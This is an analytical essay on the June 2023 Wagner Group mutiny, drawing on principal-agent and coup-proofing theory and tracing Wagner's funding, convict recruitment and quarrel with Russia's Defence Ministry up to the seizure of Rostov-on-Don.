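# The 2023 Wagner Group mutiny and why autocrats distrust semi-independent armed forces

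## Why rulers arm forces outside the regular army

The Wagner Group mutiny was an armed rebellion by a Russian mercenary company against the command of the Russian army. On 24 June 2023 Wagner's fighters, led by the businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin, seized a military headquarters in the southern city of Rostov-on-Don and sent a column of vehicles towards Moscow. They turned back the same day. The Russian state had armed and paid these men, and they had been fighting its war in Ukraine until a few weeks earlier.

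The political scientist Zoltan Barany thought that Russia had seen no rupture inside its security establishment comparable to the Wagner mutiny since the Civil War of 1917–22. In *Putin Just Learned Why You Don't Trust Mercenaries*, Barany (2023) also repeated Machiavelli's warning that mercenaries are hard to control and sometimes turn on their employer. Rulers have kept hiring mercenaries in the five centuries since that warning, so they presumably get something in return for the risk.

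Wagner was a private military company (PMC), a firm that supplies fighters for pay. Russian law banned such firms, yet the state used and funded them. A PMC is one kind of armed auxiliary, a force that fights for a ruler but stands wholly or partly outside the regular army's chain of command. The Kadyrovites, a Chechen regiment, are another kind. Modern Diplomacy's *How Putin's Coup-Proofing Measures Have Undermined Russia's War Effort in Ukraine* (2023) describes them as in effect the private army of Ramzan Kadyrov, Chechnya's Kremlin-appointed leader. *Wartime Russian Civil-Military Relations* (Waller and Overfield, 2025) calls the heads of such forces "political-military barons" because they have direct patronage ties to decision-makers.

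The Defence Ministry runs Russia's regular armed forces, which include the GRU, the military intelligence agency. President Vladimir Putin created Rosgvardia, the National Guard, in 2016 for internal security, and it reports directly to him.

### What the ruler gets

One benefit is deniability. If fighters who wear no state uniform kill civilians, or die in a country where the government claims to have no troops, it can call them private citizens. Russia's ban on PMCs made this easier, because the government could argue that a firm with no legal existence was not carrying out state policy. But a ruler who wants to deny ties to a force cannot openly inspect its books or put it under a general.

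Rulers also arm outside forces because the death of a hired man loses them less support than the death of a mobilised reservist, whose family never expected him to go to war. Putin's conduct in 2022 suggests that he took this risk seriously. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2023), he was reluctant to announce a mobilisation in early summer, when the army had already suffered severe damage, and the shortage of men led to the defeats at Kharkiv and Kherson later that year. Wagner filled part of the gap, partly with convicts. After the mutiny, RAND's *All Is Not Well on Russian Front Lines* (2023) pointed out that if Wagner left Ukraine, regular units would suffer more casualties when they could hardly absorb them.

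An auxiliary force also lets a ruler bypass a weak bureaucracy. Review of Democracy's *Why is the Russian bureaucracy failing in the face of war?* (2023) argues that strictly vertical administrations carry out decisions well enough but make more mistakes, some of them fatal, in complex and uncertain situations such as war. A ruler in a hurry therefore has reason to turn to a commander who can hire, buy and improvise without going through a ministry.

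Finally, a ruler can use an auxiliary force as a counterweight to the generals. In Barany's reading, Putin tolerated Prigozhin for this reason, at least until early 2023, because he did not fully trust his generals and cannot have been satisfied with their handling of the war. Kadyrov seems to have understood the arrangement. He criticised the military leadership but spared Putin, and he advertised his Chechens as better fighters than the regulars, perhaps, as Modern Diplomacy suggests, to make himself look indispensable.

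All four benefits depend on keeping the force outside the regular chain of command. If Wagner were under a general, the state could no longer disown it, its dead would count as army losses, its requests would go through the ministry, and it would not serve as a counterweight to the army. A ruler who wants these benefits therefore has to accept less control over the force.

### When an armed agent obeys

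Economists call the ruler's difficulty a principal-agent problem. The principal, here the ruler, wants something done, but the agent who does it has its own interests and information the ruler lacks. Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University, applied this idea to the study of armies. In *The Civil-military Problematique* (1996), he described the basic puzzle as how to have a military strong enough to do what civilians ask and subordinate enough to do only that.

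Feaver's later book treats obedience as a calculation. An agent "works" when it diligently pursues what the principal wants, and otherwise it "shirks". A force that storms a town its government wanted left alone is shirking, however hard it fights. A general who exaggerates a threat to get a bigger budget is also shirking. *Agency Theory*, an article that applies Feaver's ideas to Africa, compares such a general to a car mechanic who advises on repairs and then charges for them.

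The principal can watch his agent in several ways. He can delegate little, by drawing up the war plans and rules of engagement himself, and he can choose commanders carefully. He can rely on what Feaver calls "fire alarms", third parties such as journalists or rival services that have their own reasons to report misconduct. He can also use more intrusive "police patrols", which consist of audits, inspections and compulsory reports. He can take back authority he has delegated. Because soldiers value autonomy, he can also promise to watch less closely if they behave. Close monitoring is burdensome, and the Ashbrook Center's *Civilian Rumsfeld* notes that the greater the burden, the less intrusive the monitoring is likely to be.

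Feaver's list of punishments includes closer monitoring, budget cuts, forced retirement, military courts and, finally, extralegal action. This last category covers both a private rebuke and Stalin's shooting of thousands of officers in the 1930s.

Economists usually assume that a principal who detects shirking will punish it. Feaver dropped that assumption. For Feaver (2003), in *Armed Servants*, obedience depends on whether the agent expects civilians to catch misbehaviour and also to punish it. A simplified notation makes the point clearer. Let G be what the agent gains by shirking and L what it loses if punished. Let p be the chance of detection, and q the chance that punishment follows detection. The agent obeys when

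p × q × L > G.

When a commander pads his payroll, the ruler's problem is mainly detecting it, but when he marches on a city, everyone can see him and the outcome depends on whether the ruler can punish him. Punishment becomes less likely as the force grows, because the ruler has to fight a strong force to punish it. Better surveillance does not remove this difficulty, which is special to armed agents.

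Even secure democracies punish insubordinate generals unevenly. In *Toward a Theory of Civil–Military Punishment*, Bessner and Lorber (2012) examined two American cases in which they saw little doubt that a general had been insubordinate. Harry Truman dismissed General Douglas MacArthur during the Korean War, but General Colin Powell kept his post after successfully resisting Bill Clinton's plan to let gay people serve openly.

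Feaver designed the theory for mature democracies, where soldiers accept that civilians have the right to punish them. He called a coup "the ultimate in shirking", because the old agent becomes the new principal, but he thought the theory would need significant changes to fit coup-prone states. *Agency Theory* argues instead that the theory already applies wherever ruler and force are separate parties with separate aims, though rulers differ in whether they can monitor and punish. That seems right, and it makes the framework usable for Russia. The article's remedy is for regional organisations to punish in the ruler's place, as when southern African states intervened in Lesotho in 1998 after a suspected coup. This fits Russia less well, because Putin had no such body above him and could only set some of his forces against others.

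### Coup-proofing and the commitment problem

A mutiny is armed disobedience by a force against its superiors, while a coup is an attempt to take control of the state. A ruler facing an advancing armed column may not know which it is, so he prepares for a coup. Measures that make it harder for armed men to remove him are called coup-proofing. One such measure is counterbalancing, in which he keeps several rival armed forces so that no single one can seize power unopposed. The rivals also help him detect plots, since each has reason to inform on the others.

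The regular army may resent forces armed outside its ranks. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) starts from the puzzle that dictators manage to fragment their armed forces despite a significant risk that the military will retaliate. The force meant to counterbalance the army may also become the threat itself. The obvious remedy then is to integrate it by bringing it under the contracts, pay and command of a state body.

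Integration creates a commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because one side cannot credibly promise to honour it once the other has given up its strength. Suppose a ruler offers a militia leader rank, money and safety in return for his men. The leader may well prefer this to war, but he knows that once he hands over his men, he cannot hold the ruler to the deal. So he may refuse terms that would leave both sides better off if both kept them. If the ruler sets a deadline, the leader also has a reason to fight before it, while he still has an army.

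### Why a ruler may prefer a mediocre subordinate

Egorov and Sonin's model in *Dictators and Their Viziers* centres on the agent's skill. The dictator needs a close subordinate, a vizier, but fears that he will join a plot. An able vizier is better informed, so he can better judge which plotters are likely to win. That makes him more dangerous than a less able one, even if he is just as fond of the dictator.

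Suppose, using invented numbers, that one plot in four is strong enough to succeed. A vizier gains 2 by joining a plot that succeeds, loses 1 by joining one that fails, and gets 0 by staying loyal. A dull vizier cannot tell strong plots from weak ones, so his expected gain from joining is (1/4 × 2) − (3/4 × 1) = −1/4, and he always stays loyal. An able vizier turns down the weak plots and joins the strong ones, gaining 2. His dictator gets better advice on ordinary days but falls to the first strong plot. A heavier penalty for failure would not protect the dictator, because the able vizier never joins a plot that fails.

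Egorov and Sonin conclude that dictators trade competence for loyalty, and that weak and vulnerable dictators do so most. They also find that the best punishment for failed plotters would be something less than death, but a dictator cannot commit himself to stopping there. They count this commitment problem among the reasons democracies have more talented people in government.

In *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013), a column for The Moscow Times, Sonin called the model a "toy model" that gives a rough idea of how things work but can't make precise forecasts. Zakharov (2016), in *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates*, reaches the trade-off differently. In his model, the subordinate chooses how loyal to be, and that choice depends on his prospects elsewhere. A subordinate whom any successor would employ has less reason to protect the current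 ruler. The political scientist Scott Gehlbach and two co-authors are working on a model even closer to the Wagner case, in which, as Gehlbach describes it, the agent can try to become the principal.

The same tension in whole forces is called the loyalty-effectiveness trade-off. Measures that make a force safer for the ruler tend to make it worse at fighting, and vice versa. A ruler may try to escape this trade-off by keeping his generals loyal and mediocre and hiring an able outsider with his own armed force to win the battles. But an able outsider can also judge whether a plot would succeed, including one of his own.

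### Did coup-proofing spoil the 2022 invasion?

Russia's top command fits the pattern at first sight. The Hudson Institute's *Ukraine Military Situation Report* pointed out that Defence Minister Sergei Shoigu and Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the general staff, kept their posts despite their failures, and took this as proof that loyalty counted for more than skill. An academic study of the invasion goes much further. It asks why an army that appeared ready for war failed to overrun Ukraine's defences, and traces the army's poor performance in combat to six coup-proofing measures by Putin:

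- large payrolls and generous funding for the military
- tolerance of corruption and lucrative side-dealings
- military fiefdoms
- counterbalancing
- rotation of officers and purges of the politically disloyal
- personal micromanagement of campaigns

On this account, the measures together reduced the army's autonomy, helped inept loyalists rise faster and discouraged the branches from cooperating. They also led to heavy losses and made it normal to coerce soldiers.

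Each of the six steps is plausible on its own, but most can be explained without coup-proofing. States raise military pay to recruit soldiers. Generals steal wherever nobody stops them, whether or not the ruler intends the theft as a bribe. Counting these as coup-proofing requires knowing what Putin intended, and battlefield results cannot show that.

Other evidence suggests that Putin had no long-standing habit of micromanaging the military. According to the Carnegie Endowment, he let it fight as it saw fit and left defence reform to the generals. The exception was 2007–2012, when a civilian minister, Anatoly Serdyukov, forced through changes that greatly improved the army. On this evidence, Russia suffered from too little civilian interference before the war. ECFR's *Brass tacks* likewise puts more weight on imbalances in how civilians control the military than on equipment, doctrine or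 training, a view that does not depend on Putin having feared a coup.

Other explanations for Russia's poor military performance in Ukraine do not involve coups. Barany's *Armies and Autocrats* (2023) begins with Putin's monopoly of control, which drove honest debate out of defence policy, but also cites failed reform, an inability to attract talented young people and the state of the arms industry. PONARS Eurasia, a network of scholars, points to operational plans that did not fit Russia's loosely defined aims, untrained troops and bad logistics. Technology may also have mattered. The Swedish Institute of International Affairs' *Russia’s military failures in Ukraine* notes that Russia had nothing like the superiority over Ukraine that American forces had over Iraq. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Roots of Russian Military Dysfunction* (2023) blames habits endemic to Russian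 social and political culture, while The Conversation's *Russia’s problems on the battlefield stem from failures at the top* traces the rigid command structure to both coup-proofing and the Soviet inheritance.

Coup-proofing very likely made the Russian army worse, but one invasion cannot show by how much, because the army had other faults too. It is also unclear how much danger the regular army posed to Putin. RUSI's *The Imperfect Equilibrium of Russian Civil–Military Relations* notes that Russia has had no successful military coup since 1801, but that would be true whether coup-proofing had worked or had never been necessary. Gorenburg (2025), in *The Role of the Military in Russian Politics*, judges that the country's leaders have kept clear civilian control over the armed forces. The Wagner fighters who drove on Moscow in 2023 belonged to a force that the state had chosen to keep outside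 the regular army.

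## How Wagner acquired its own money, men and audience, 2014 to May 2023

Yevgeny Prigozhin was a caterer before he ran Wagner. Born in Leningrad in 1961, he spent the 1980s in prison for robbery, sold hot dogs after his release in 1990, and then opened a restaurant where the mayor of St Petersburg sometimes ate with his deputy, Vladimir Putin. As president, Putin brought foreign guests for Prigozhin to serve, and large state contracts followed. Forbes Russia found that by 2015 his companies had won contracts worth more than 92 billion roubles to feed the army, according to Walker and Sauer's *The ascent of Putin's chef*. Prigozhin was rich, but the state could ruin him by giving its catering contracts to someone else.

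### The founding and the base at Molkino

Insiders disagree about who started Wagner. Prigozhin denied any link to it for years and sued journalists who reported one. Meduza's *Prigozhin admits to creating PMC Wagner in 2014* (2022) reports that in September 2022 he claimed to have formed the group himself, after the Cossack volunteers he met at training ranges did not suit him. A former Defence Ministry official told Walker and Sauer that Prigozhin came to the ministry in the summer of 2014 and asked for land for training "volunteers" with no official tie to the army. "The orders come from Papa," he told officials there, meaning Putin. The former official believed that Prigozhin had pitched the idea to Putin, and dismissed the theory that the GRU was behind it from the start.

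An opinion article in The Moscow Times (2019) gives the opposite account, in which the General Staff approached an unwilling Prigozhin. CSIS's *Band of Brothers* names a different founder, Dmitry Utkin, who had left the GRU as a lieutenant colonel in 2013 and whose call sign gave the group its name, though it allows that he may have been a front man. The generals later lost control of Wagner if they built it, but never fully had control if Prigozhin sold Putin on the idea over their heads. The official's account fits the later quarrels better, but it rests on one anonymous man from a ministry that by 2023 had good reason to disown Wagner.

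Whoever had the idea, the early Wagner could not have worked without the army. Its main base was at Molkino in southern Russia, next to the base of a GRU special forces brigade, and GRU soldiers guarded the first checkpoint on the way to both. CSIS also describes three telephone calls from 2014–15, intercepted by Ukraine, in which Utkin reported to a GRU colonel and to the chief of staff of Russia's 58th Army. Wagner's men flew on air force transports and recovered in military hospitals. They often carried passports from a Moscow office that serves almost exclusively people linked to the Defence Ministry. In testimony to the US Congress, *The GRU, Yevgeny Prigozhin, and Russia’s Wagner Group*, Marten (2020) suggested that "Wagner" might by then be only a name for something the Russian state did.

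Marten also thought that, besides providing deniability, the ban on private military companies let the state prosecute the head of any such company as a mercenary if he became disloyal or kept too much for himself. The state had done something similar in 2013, when the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, arrested the leaders of the Slavonic Corps, a forerunner of Wagner, after they returned from a defeat in Syria. They went to prison for three years, though outsiders have not established what they did wrong.

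### Money from oilfields and from the budget

Prigozhin's first large income from fighting came from Syria, where Wagner deployed in 2015 to support President Bashar al-Assad. The Moscow Times (2017) described a contract between Syria's state oil company and Evro Polis, a Moscow firm linked to Prigozhin. Evro Polis would receive a quarter of the profits from any oil and gas fields it took from Islamic State. In 2020, two years after the United States sanctioned it, Evro Polis had sales of $134 million and a net profit of $90 million. Novaya Gazeta Europe (2023), citing a Financial Times investigation, reported that Prigozhin's companies took in more than $250 million over four years.

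That may be too low. The Moscow Times' *Russian Oil Deals in Syria Linked to Putin’s Chef* (2020) cites an estimate that his companies extracted $20 million worth of Syrian resources a month in 2018, which would be $240 million for the year. The two figures are hard to reconcile unless the estimate is wrong or much of the income went unrecorded. RUSI's *How Wagner Group Lost Syria* makes unrecorded income plausible, since its Syrian sources remember a bonanza in which Prigozhin and his local partners paid no taxes or customs duties. It also reports that he seems to have kept most of the profit from the Kremlin, and that people in Wagner's financial operation spoke of a war chest that funded ventures elsewhere.

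The oil business also led to Wagner's best-known disaster before Ukraine. In February 2018 its men, with about 500 pro-government Syrian fighters, attacked gas fields that American special forces were protecting near Deir al-Zour. The Americans warned the Russian command by hotline, and it replied, "They're not ours." American air strikes then killed probably dozens of Wagner's men, according to Marten. Prigozhin later alleged that the Russian command had known of the plan, which it denied. He was already quarrelling with the Defence Ministry over money, because it had stopped paying his invoices in 2017. He sued it several times and mostly won, which few Russian contractors could have managed without Putin's protection.

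Prigozhin probably earned less from Africa than is commonly assumed. Wagner worked in Sudan, the Central African Republic, Libya, Mozambique and Mali, and his firms often took mining rights alongside the security work. C4ADS's *Unearthed* (2024) traces how the early gold ventures moved supplies and money through ordinary banks and carriers. Marten found little evidence that he made a profit on any foreign mining or energy, and noted that people sifted dirt with sieves at the gold and diamond mines he guarded in Sudan and the Central African Republic. Company accounts that surfaced later contradict her on Syrian oil but support her on Sudan, where his gold company M Invest had sales of only $2.6 million in 2021. Transparency International Russia's *Wagner’s Africa Gold Trade* (2025) puts earnings from African gold since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine at over $2.5 billion, but that total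 includes Wagner's successors and two years after Prigozhin's death, so it cannot show what he had in 2023.

By then the state was paying him much more than any mine. On 27 June 2023, three days after the mutiny, Putin told a gathering of soldiers that all of Wagner's funding had come from the budget. MEMRI's *Russian President Vladimir Putin* (2023) reprints the Kremlin's English transcript, which contains these sums for May 2022 to May 2023:

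| Item | Billion roubles |
|---|---|
| Wagner: wages | 70.384 |
| Wagner: bonuses | 15.877 |
| Wagner: insurance | 110.179 |
| Concord, Prigozhin's holding company: army catering | 80 |

Wages and bonuses came to 86.262 billion roubles, or nearly $1 billion at the exchange rate MEMRI uses. That is about four times the figure the Financial Times found for Prigozhin's companies over four years. Insurance cost more than pay, unsurprisingly for a force losing men so fast. Putin said he hoped nobody had stolen anything, or at least not a lot.

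Interfax's *Wagner Group fully funded from Russian budget* takes the same figures from the same speech, so it does not corroborate them, and Putin had an obvious motive to present the mutineers as ungrateful employees. The wage figure is believable. It works out at about 144,000 roubles ($1,650) a month each for a force of 50,000, or more because Wagner was smaller in some months. The claim that the state paid for everything is harder to accept, given the Syrian profits. Most of the money Prigozhin spent on the war in Ukraine was the state's, but he also had a reserve of his own and a network of companies that the ministry did not run.

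### Men from the prisons

Wagner was a small force before 2022. In late 2017 the Associated Press counted thousands of Russian contractors in Syria and at least 73 deaths among them in two years. Wagner began in the Central African Republic with 170 trainers. The Kremlin did not need it for the invasion of Ukraine until the summer of 2022, when the army was short of infantry and Putin was putting off mobilisation.

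Prigozhin recruited new men from prisons. According to The Economist, a video that appeared to show him recruiting convicts circulated on 13 September 2022. He told the inmates that they would probably die at the front, but that anyone who survived six months would go free with a pardon and good pay. A prisoner from one of the jails he visited told Walker and Sauer, "He's one of us, in the end." The prisoner thought many had signed up because they believed Prigozhin would get them released, though they would not have believed the same promise from the authorities.

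So a prisoner who survived had reason to feel that he owed his freedom to Prigozhin personally, even though only the state could pardon him. He also had reason to be afraid. Andrei Medvedev, a former Wagner commander who fled to Norway, knew of at least ten killings of men who had disobeyed orders and had seen some of them himself. When a video appeared of a deserter being murdered with a sledgehammer, Prigozhin commented, "A dog's death for a dog." Marat Gabidullin, another former commander, thought the group had changed from "a band of brothers" to "combat serfs". The prisoner's account explains why men enlisted, but it is weaker evidence that they would follow Prigozhin against the state, especially as their reward for fighting was to go home.

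Most estimates of Wagner's size and losses come from people with a stake in them. Western intelligence agencies put Wagner at about 50,000 men in early 2023, tens of thousands of them former prisoners. Around the same time Mykhailo Podolyak, an adviser to Ukraine's president, claimed that it had recruited more than 38,000 prisoners, and put its killed, wounded, captured and missing at 30,000. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Prigozhin again says Wagner won’t sign contracts with Russia’s MoD* (2023) reports that in June Prigozhin put his own dead at 20,000 while asking whether they had to sign contracts too, so he also had a reason to give a high number. The two loss figures do not contradict each other, because Prigozhin counted only deaths and spoke four months later. If his figure is roughly right, Wagner's deaths equalled about two-fifths of its peak strength.

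Wagner's heavy weapons came from the Russian state. Video from eastern Ukraine in January 2015 showed Wagner troops with new Russian armoured trucks, and in 2020 the US Africa Command reported that Russia had sent 14 MiG-29 fighters and several attack aircraft to support its campaign in Libya. After the mutiny, Russian media reported that Wagner was preparing to hand heavy equipment over to the army. Prigozhin did not need to own the vehicles to control them, because once his men had them in his camps, the ministry could no longer recover them simply by demanding their return.

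### Bakhmut and the shortage of shells

Wagner committed most of this strength to Bakhmut, a town in Ukraine's Donetsk region. By the summer of 2022 it was fighting near the town, and it sent convicts forward in repeated assaults. In January 2023 it took Soledar, a smaller town to the north, which was Russia's first territorial gain in months. Prigozhin released a video calling his men "probably the most experienced army in the world today" and accusing the Defence Ministry of trying to steal the victory.

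In February 2023 Prigozhin announced that Wagner had stopped recruiting prisoners, who had been its main source of recruits, and the Defence Ministry began to enlist convicts for its own units. Wagner now had to finish the battle for Bakhmut largely with the men it had, while the ministry controlled the supply of shells.

Prigozhin claimed that the defence ministry was deliberately starving him of ammunition. On 5 May he filmed himself among the bodies of his fighters, shouted at Shoigu and Gerasimov, the heads of the ministry and the general staff, by name, and threatened to leave Bakhmut within days. He stayed, declared the town captured on 20 May and then began handing his positions over to regular troops. The ministry denied withholding shells. The whole army was rationing them by then, so scarcity alone could explain why Wagner received fewer. Either way, Prigozhin had learned that he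 could not fight a long battle without Shoigu's consent. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Governor of the grey zone* (2023), written in April, took the shell dispute and the slow progress at Bakhmut as signs that Prigozhin's fearsome image in the newspapers was largely a persona.

### An audience on Telegram

Prigozhin's persona had real followers, though. He already knew how to shape opinion online, having founded the St Petersburg "troll farm" that the United States accused of meddling in its 2016 election. During the war in Ukraine he used Telegram, a messaging service that drew audiences away from state television after the invasion. In a memo for PONARS Eurasia, the political scientists Margarita Zavadskaya and Jussi Lassila explain that officials had to repeat that the operation was going to plan, which nationalists who followed the war closely knew was false. Prigozhin described the failures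 in coarse language and became the one prominent figure these nationalists believed.

Prigozhin criticised Shoigu and Gerasimov but left Putin alone for most of this time, much as Ramzan Kadyrov had done. The political scientist Ivan Krastev called him the leader of "anti-elite Putinism". Lassila's *Pro-war reactions to PMC Wagner before and after Its mutiny*, which studied pro-war writers from May to August 2023, found that they backed Prigozhin but not the Defence Ministry before the mutiny. His reputation among them came largely from challenging the ministry.

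Polls suggest that Prigozhin also had support among the wider public, but that it was shallow. *Russia after the Wagner mutiny* (Lassila and Zavadskaya, 2023) cites a survey by the Russian pollster Levada Center in which 58 per cent of respondents fully or somewhat supported him on the eve of the mutiny. Only 19 per cent were ready to back him in a presidential election, and in another poll 21 per cent thought him at all capable of governing. Surveys are a poor guide in a country that has had no competitive elections since 1999. Even so, this much support made it awkward for the ministry to punish him for insubordination that a serving general would not have got away with.

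Putin could have stopped the campaign but did not. Lassila and Zavadskaya think that his subordinates probably gave him incomplete information and that he expected Prigozhin to submit to the ministry eventually.

### Was Wagner a "pocket of effectiveness"?

Putin had allowed Wagner to grow into what Zavadskaya and Lassila, in a PONARS memo, call a "pocket of effectiveness", a unit that works well inside a mostly ineffective state because it is exempt from the rules around it. The political scientist Barbara Geddes developed the idea from Latin American agencies that had autonomy, a political patron, clear goals and accountability, good leadership, professional standards and enough money. The Russian army suffered from theft (military courts disclosed more than 12,000 cases of corruption in eight years) and from officers who were afraid to report bad news. Prigozhin had his own assets and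 no direct supervision from the ministry, so he could act where the generals could not. On this account, Wagner's autonomy led to both its effectiveness and its disloyalty.

Wagner's results in Ukraine may have come from expendable prisoners and army supplies. Any commander with tens of thousands of convicts, the army's shells and freedom to shoot men who refused to advance might have taken Bakhmut. Wagner's record before it had the convicts is mixed. Syrian officials valued it as a shock force, since their own army had few aggressive units and Moscow did not want to commit regular troops. But it left Mozambique around March 2020 after repeated ambushes by Islamist rebels, and it failed to help the Libyan warlord Khalifa Haftar take Tripoli. Marten judged in 2020 that the group was "often ineffective".

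The Defence Ministry took over Wagner's Syrian business after the mutiny and kept most of the staff, but RUSI reports that profits collapsed. This seems to support Zavadskaya and Lassila, since much the same staff made less money under the ministry. But the test is only partial, because the Syrian authorities also began to demand the taxes and customs duties that Prigozhin had never paid, and that unpaid money had made up much of his profit.

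The same is true of Bakhmut. Exemption from the rules did let Wagner recruit from prisons in 2022 and use the recruits as it liked, neither of which the regular army could do. It used that freedom to accept very heavy losses. Wagner could therefore do things for Putin that the army could not, as Zavadskaya and Lassila argue, but it did not necessarily achieve more per man or shell. It also lacked most of the accountability and professional standards on Geddes's list. Putin could also withdraw the exemptions, as the closing of the prisons to Wagner had already shown.

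### What the state could still withhold

At the end of May 2023 Prigozhin had tens of thousands of men, heavy weapons, a reserve of money and a large audience. He still depended on the defence ministry for ammunition, logistics and intelligence, and on the state budget for about seven billion roubles a month in pay. His men in Africa and the Middle East relied on Russian military aircraft. In Syria, the Russian authorities were still blocking the Syrian government's attempts to take back his oil and gas contracts. The Russian army bought food from his company Concord. Prosecutors could charge anyone in Wagner with being a mercenary.

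These were strong means of controlling a contractor, but they were hard to use against an army in the middle of a battle. Stopping the pay or the shells in March would have put the assault on Bakhmut at risk and left thousands of armed men unpaid. Arresting Prigozhin would have meant getting past his guards. After Bakhmut fell, the ministry had less to lose by pressing him, and he had less to bargain with. On 10 June Shoigu ordered all volunteer units to sign contracts with his ministry before 1 July.

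## The mutiny of June 2023: why it began, how it went and why it stopped

The order of 10 June applied to "volunteer detachments". The military had earlier called Wagner a "volunteer assault unit", as The Moscow Times noted, so Prigozhin could hardly claim that the order did not concern him. The ministry presented the contracts as a benefit to the men. According to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Voluntary (but compulsory) contracts* (2023), officials said that the contracts would give volunteers legal status and organise the supply and tasks of all units in the same way. Fighters and their families would also get the same social protection as regular soldiers and their families.

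Prigozhin refused the same day. "PMC Wagner will not sign any contracts with Shoigu," he said in an audio message, adding that the minister could not control military formations properly. According to Ukrainska Pravda's *Kadyrov mercenaries sign contract that Prigozhin refused to sign* (2023), he conceded that the ministry might stop sending weapons and ammunition, but predicted that the generals would hurry back with both at the next crisis.

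Putin endorsed the order on 13 June, openly taking the ministry's side. He had been the main audience for Prigozhin's complaints, as Sukhankin (2023) observed in *The Anatomy of Prigozhin's Mutiny and the Future of Russia's Mercenary Industry*. Prigozhin refused again. In a statement published by Novaya Gazeta Europe, he welcomed state support for veterans since, as he put it, "tomorrow I may be gone", but he objected that nobody had mentioned contracts with the ministry when Wagner joined the war. He hoped that parliament would find a compromise. On 16 June he went to the Defence Ministry in person, as Kuczyński (2023) reported in *Shoigu Sets A Trap For Prigozhin In Their Latest Feud*, but the order stood.

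More than 20 other detachments had signed contracts by 22 June, according to The Moscow Times' *20 Russian Volunteer Units Sign Military Contracts* (2023), starting with Kadyrov's Akhmat force. Kadyrov probably gave up little by signing, because he governed Chechnya and his men and their families would still live under his rule whoever issued their contracts. Prigozhin, who governed no territory, controlled his men through their pay and his right to command them, and the order would transfer both to Shoigu.

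### Why a commander might choose a bad gamble

Prigozhin's bargaining position was also getting worse. The investigative journalists Irina Borogan and Andrei Soldatov, writing for CEPA, a Washington research institute, pointed out that the regular army was holding off Ukraine's summer counteroffensive without Wagner, less than a month after Prigozhin had been arguing that only Wagner could do it. Jack Watling, a specialist in land warfare, described a slower threat in RUSI's *Wagner’s March on Moscow Left Unresolved Challenges in its Wake*. Russian state enterprises had been under instructions since January 2023 to set up their own PMCs, and the gas company Gazprom already had units in the field, so Wagner was about to become one contractor among many. Prigozhin also did not want to lose the business empire he had built in Africa and elsewhere, where most of Wagner's operations were, the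 analyst Catrina Doxsee said at a panel discussion published as CSIS's *Prigozhin's Uprising* (2023).

A man in a weakening position often does best to take whatever terms are still on the table. The commitment problem explains why he might not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a ministry offers a commander terms worth 30 to him, which include his income and his immunity from prosecution. He thinks there is a two-in-three chance that the ministry will honour them once it commands his men, and that otherwise he will get nothing. Signing is then worth 2/3 × 30 = 20. If he revolts, he has a 30 per cent chance of winning something worth 100 and a 70 per cent chance of losing 10, so revolt is worth

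(0.3 × 100) − (0.7 × 10) = 23.

He revolts, although he will probably fail. If he had a guarantee he believed, signing would be worth the full 30 to him and he would not revolt. The ministry cannot easily solve this by promising more, because a bigger promise gives it more to gain by breaking its word.

Suppose also that the commander's chance of winning a revolt falls from 30 to 10 per cent once his men are under contract to the ministry. Revolt is then worth (0.1 × 100) − (0.9 × 10) = 1, so if he revolts at all, he has to do it before the deadline. A small change in his estimate of his own chances can also change his decision. If he puts them at 27 per cent instead of 30, revolt is worth 19.7, and he signs.

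Analysts at the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a Washington think tank, read Prigozhin's choice in much this way. In ISW's daily report on the war, *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, June 24, 2023*, Stepanenko, Hird and colleagues (2023) judged that he probably saw the 1 July deadline as a threat to his political survival. They thought he had gambled on defections from the army and overestimated his prospects.

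Only Putin could have given a guarantee that bound the ministry, and Watling reports that Prigozhin was no longer in close contact with Putin. But nobody can observe how much Prigozhin thought signing was worth, and with the right numbers the model would fit almost any revolt. Misjudgement may have played as large a part. On the CSIS panel, Jeffrey Mankoff argued that Prigozhin mistook Putin's tolerance of the feud for sympathy, whereas Putin had come to see an independent army under such a man as a danger. If so, Prigozhin overestimated his chances because he misread both Putin and the army.

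### 23 June: the interview and the alleged strike

On Friday 23 June Prigozhin released a video interview in which he attacked the official case for the war. He said that the Defence Ministry had deceived Putin and the public about an imminent Ukrainian attack, that President Volodymyr Zelensky had been ready to negotiate, and that Russia's losses were far higher than the published figures. The Moscow Times later reported that he had also planned to denounce the generals at a round table in parliament, but that this fell through at the last minute.

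That evening Wagner channels on Telegram circulated a video that appeared to show the aftermath of a missile strike on one of the group's camps. Prigozhin blamed the Defence Ministry. Accounts differ on how many deaths he alleged, from hundreds to 2,000. The ministry denied the attack, and journalists who examined the footage saw no craters and said the fires did not look like those that rockets leave. Three days later Doxsee still knew of no independent evidence of a strike. American intelligence officials told reporters that they had watched Wagner stockpile equipment and ammunition for weeks. Prigozhin may have had a real grievance that night, but he had almost certainly prepared to march before it arose.

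Prigozhin announced a "march for justice" to punish Shoigu and Gerasimov and said that he had 25,000 men. Many of his people had known nothing of the plan and were unsure which side to take. The FSB opened a criminal case for armed rebellion and called on Wagner's soldiers to arrest their leader. Borogan and Soldatov found this odd, since making arrests was the FSB's own job. Sergei Surovikin, who had acted as a go-between for Wagner and the army, and Vladimir Alekseyev, the first deputy head of the GRU, recorded appeals to Wagner's men to stop. Both generals had long-standing links to the group.

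### 24 June: Rostov and the road north

In the early hours of Saturday, Wagner columns crossed from occupied Luhansk into Russia's Rostov region. They surrounded the headquarters of the Southern Military District in Rostov-on-Don, a city of more than a million people from which the army ran much of the war. They took the city without firing a shot, according to an essay for the Kennan Institute. They set up checkpoints and laid mines in the centre. Prigozhin sat down in front of a camera in the headquarters courtyard with Alekseyev and a deputy defence minister, Yunus-bek Yevkurov, and demanded to see Shoigu and Gerasimov.

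Borogan and Soldatov describe Alekseyev and Yevkurov as hostages, while Watling took the scene as a sign of negotiations. He pointed out that Alekseyev had overseen Wagner's growth for nine years and that many of Prigozhin's men in effect worked for Alekseyev. Prigozhin let the headquarters keep working and announced that military aircraft in the region were flying on schedule.

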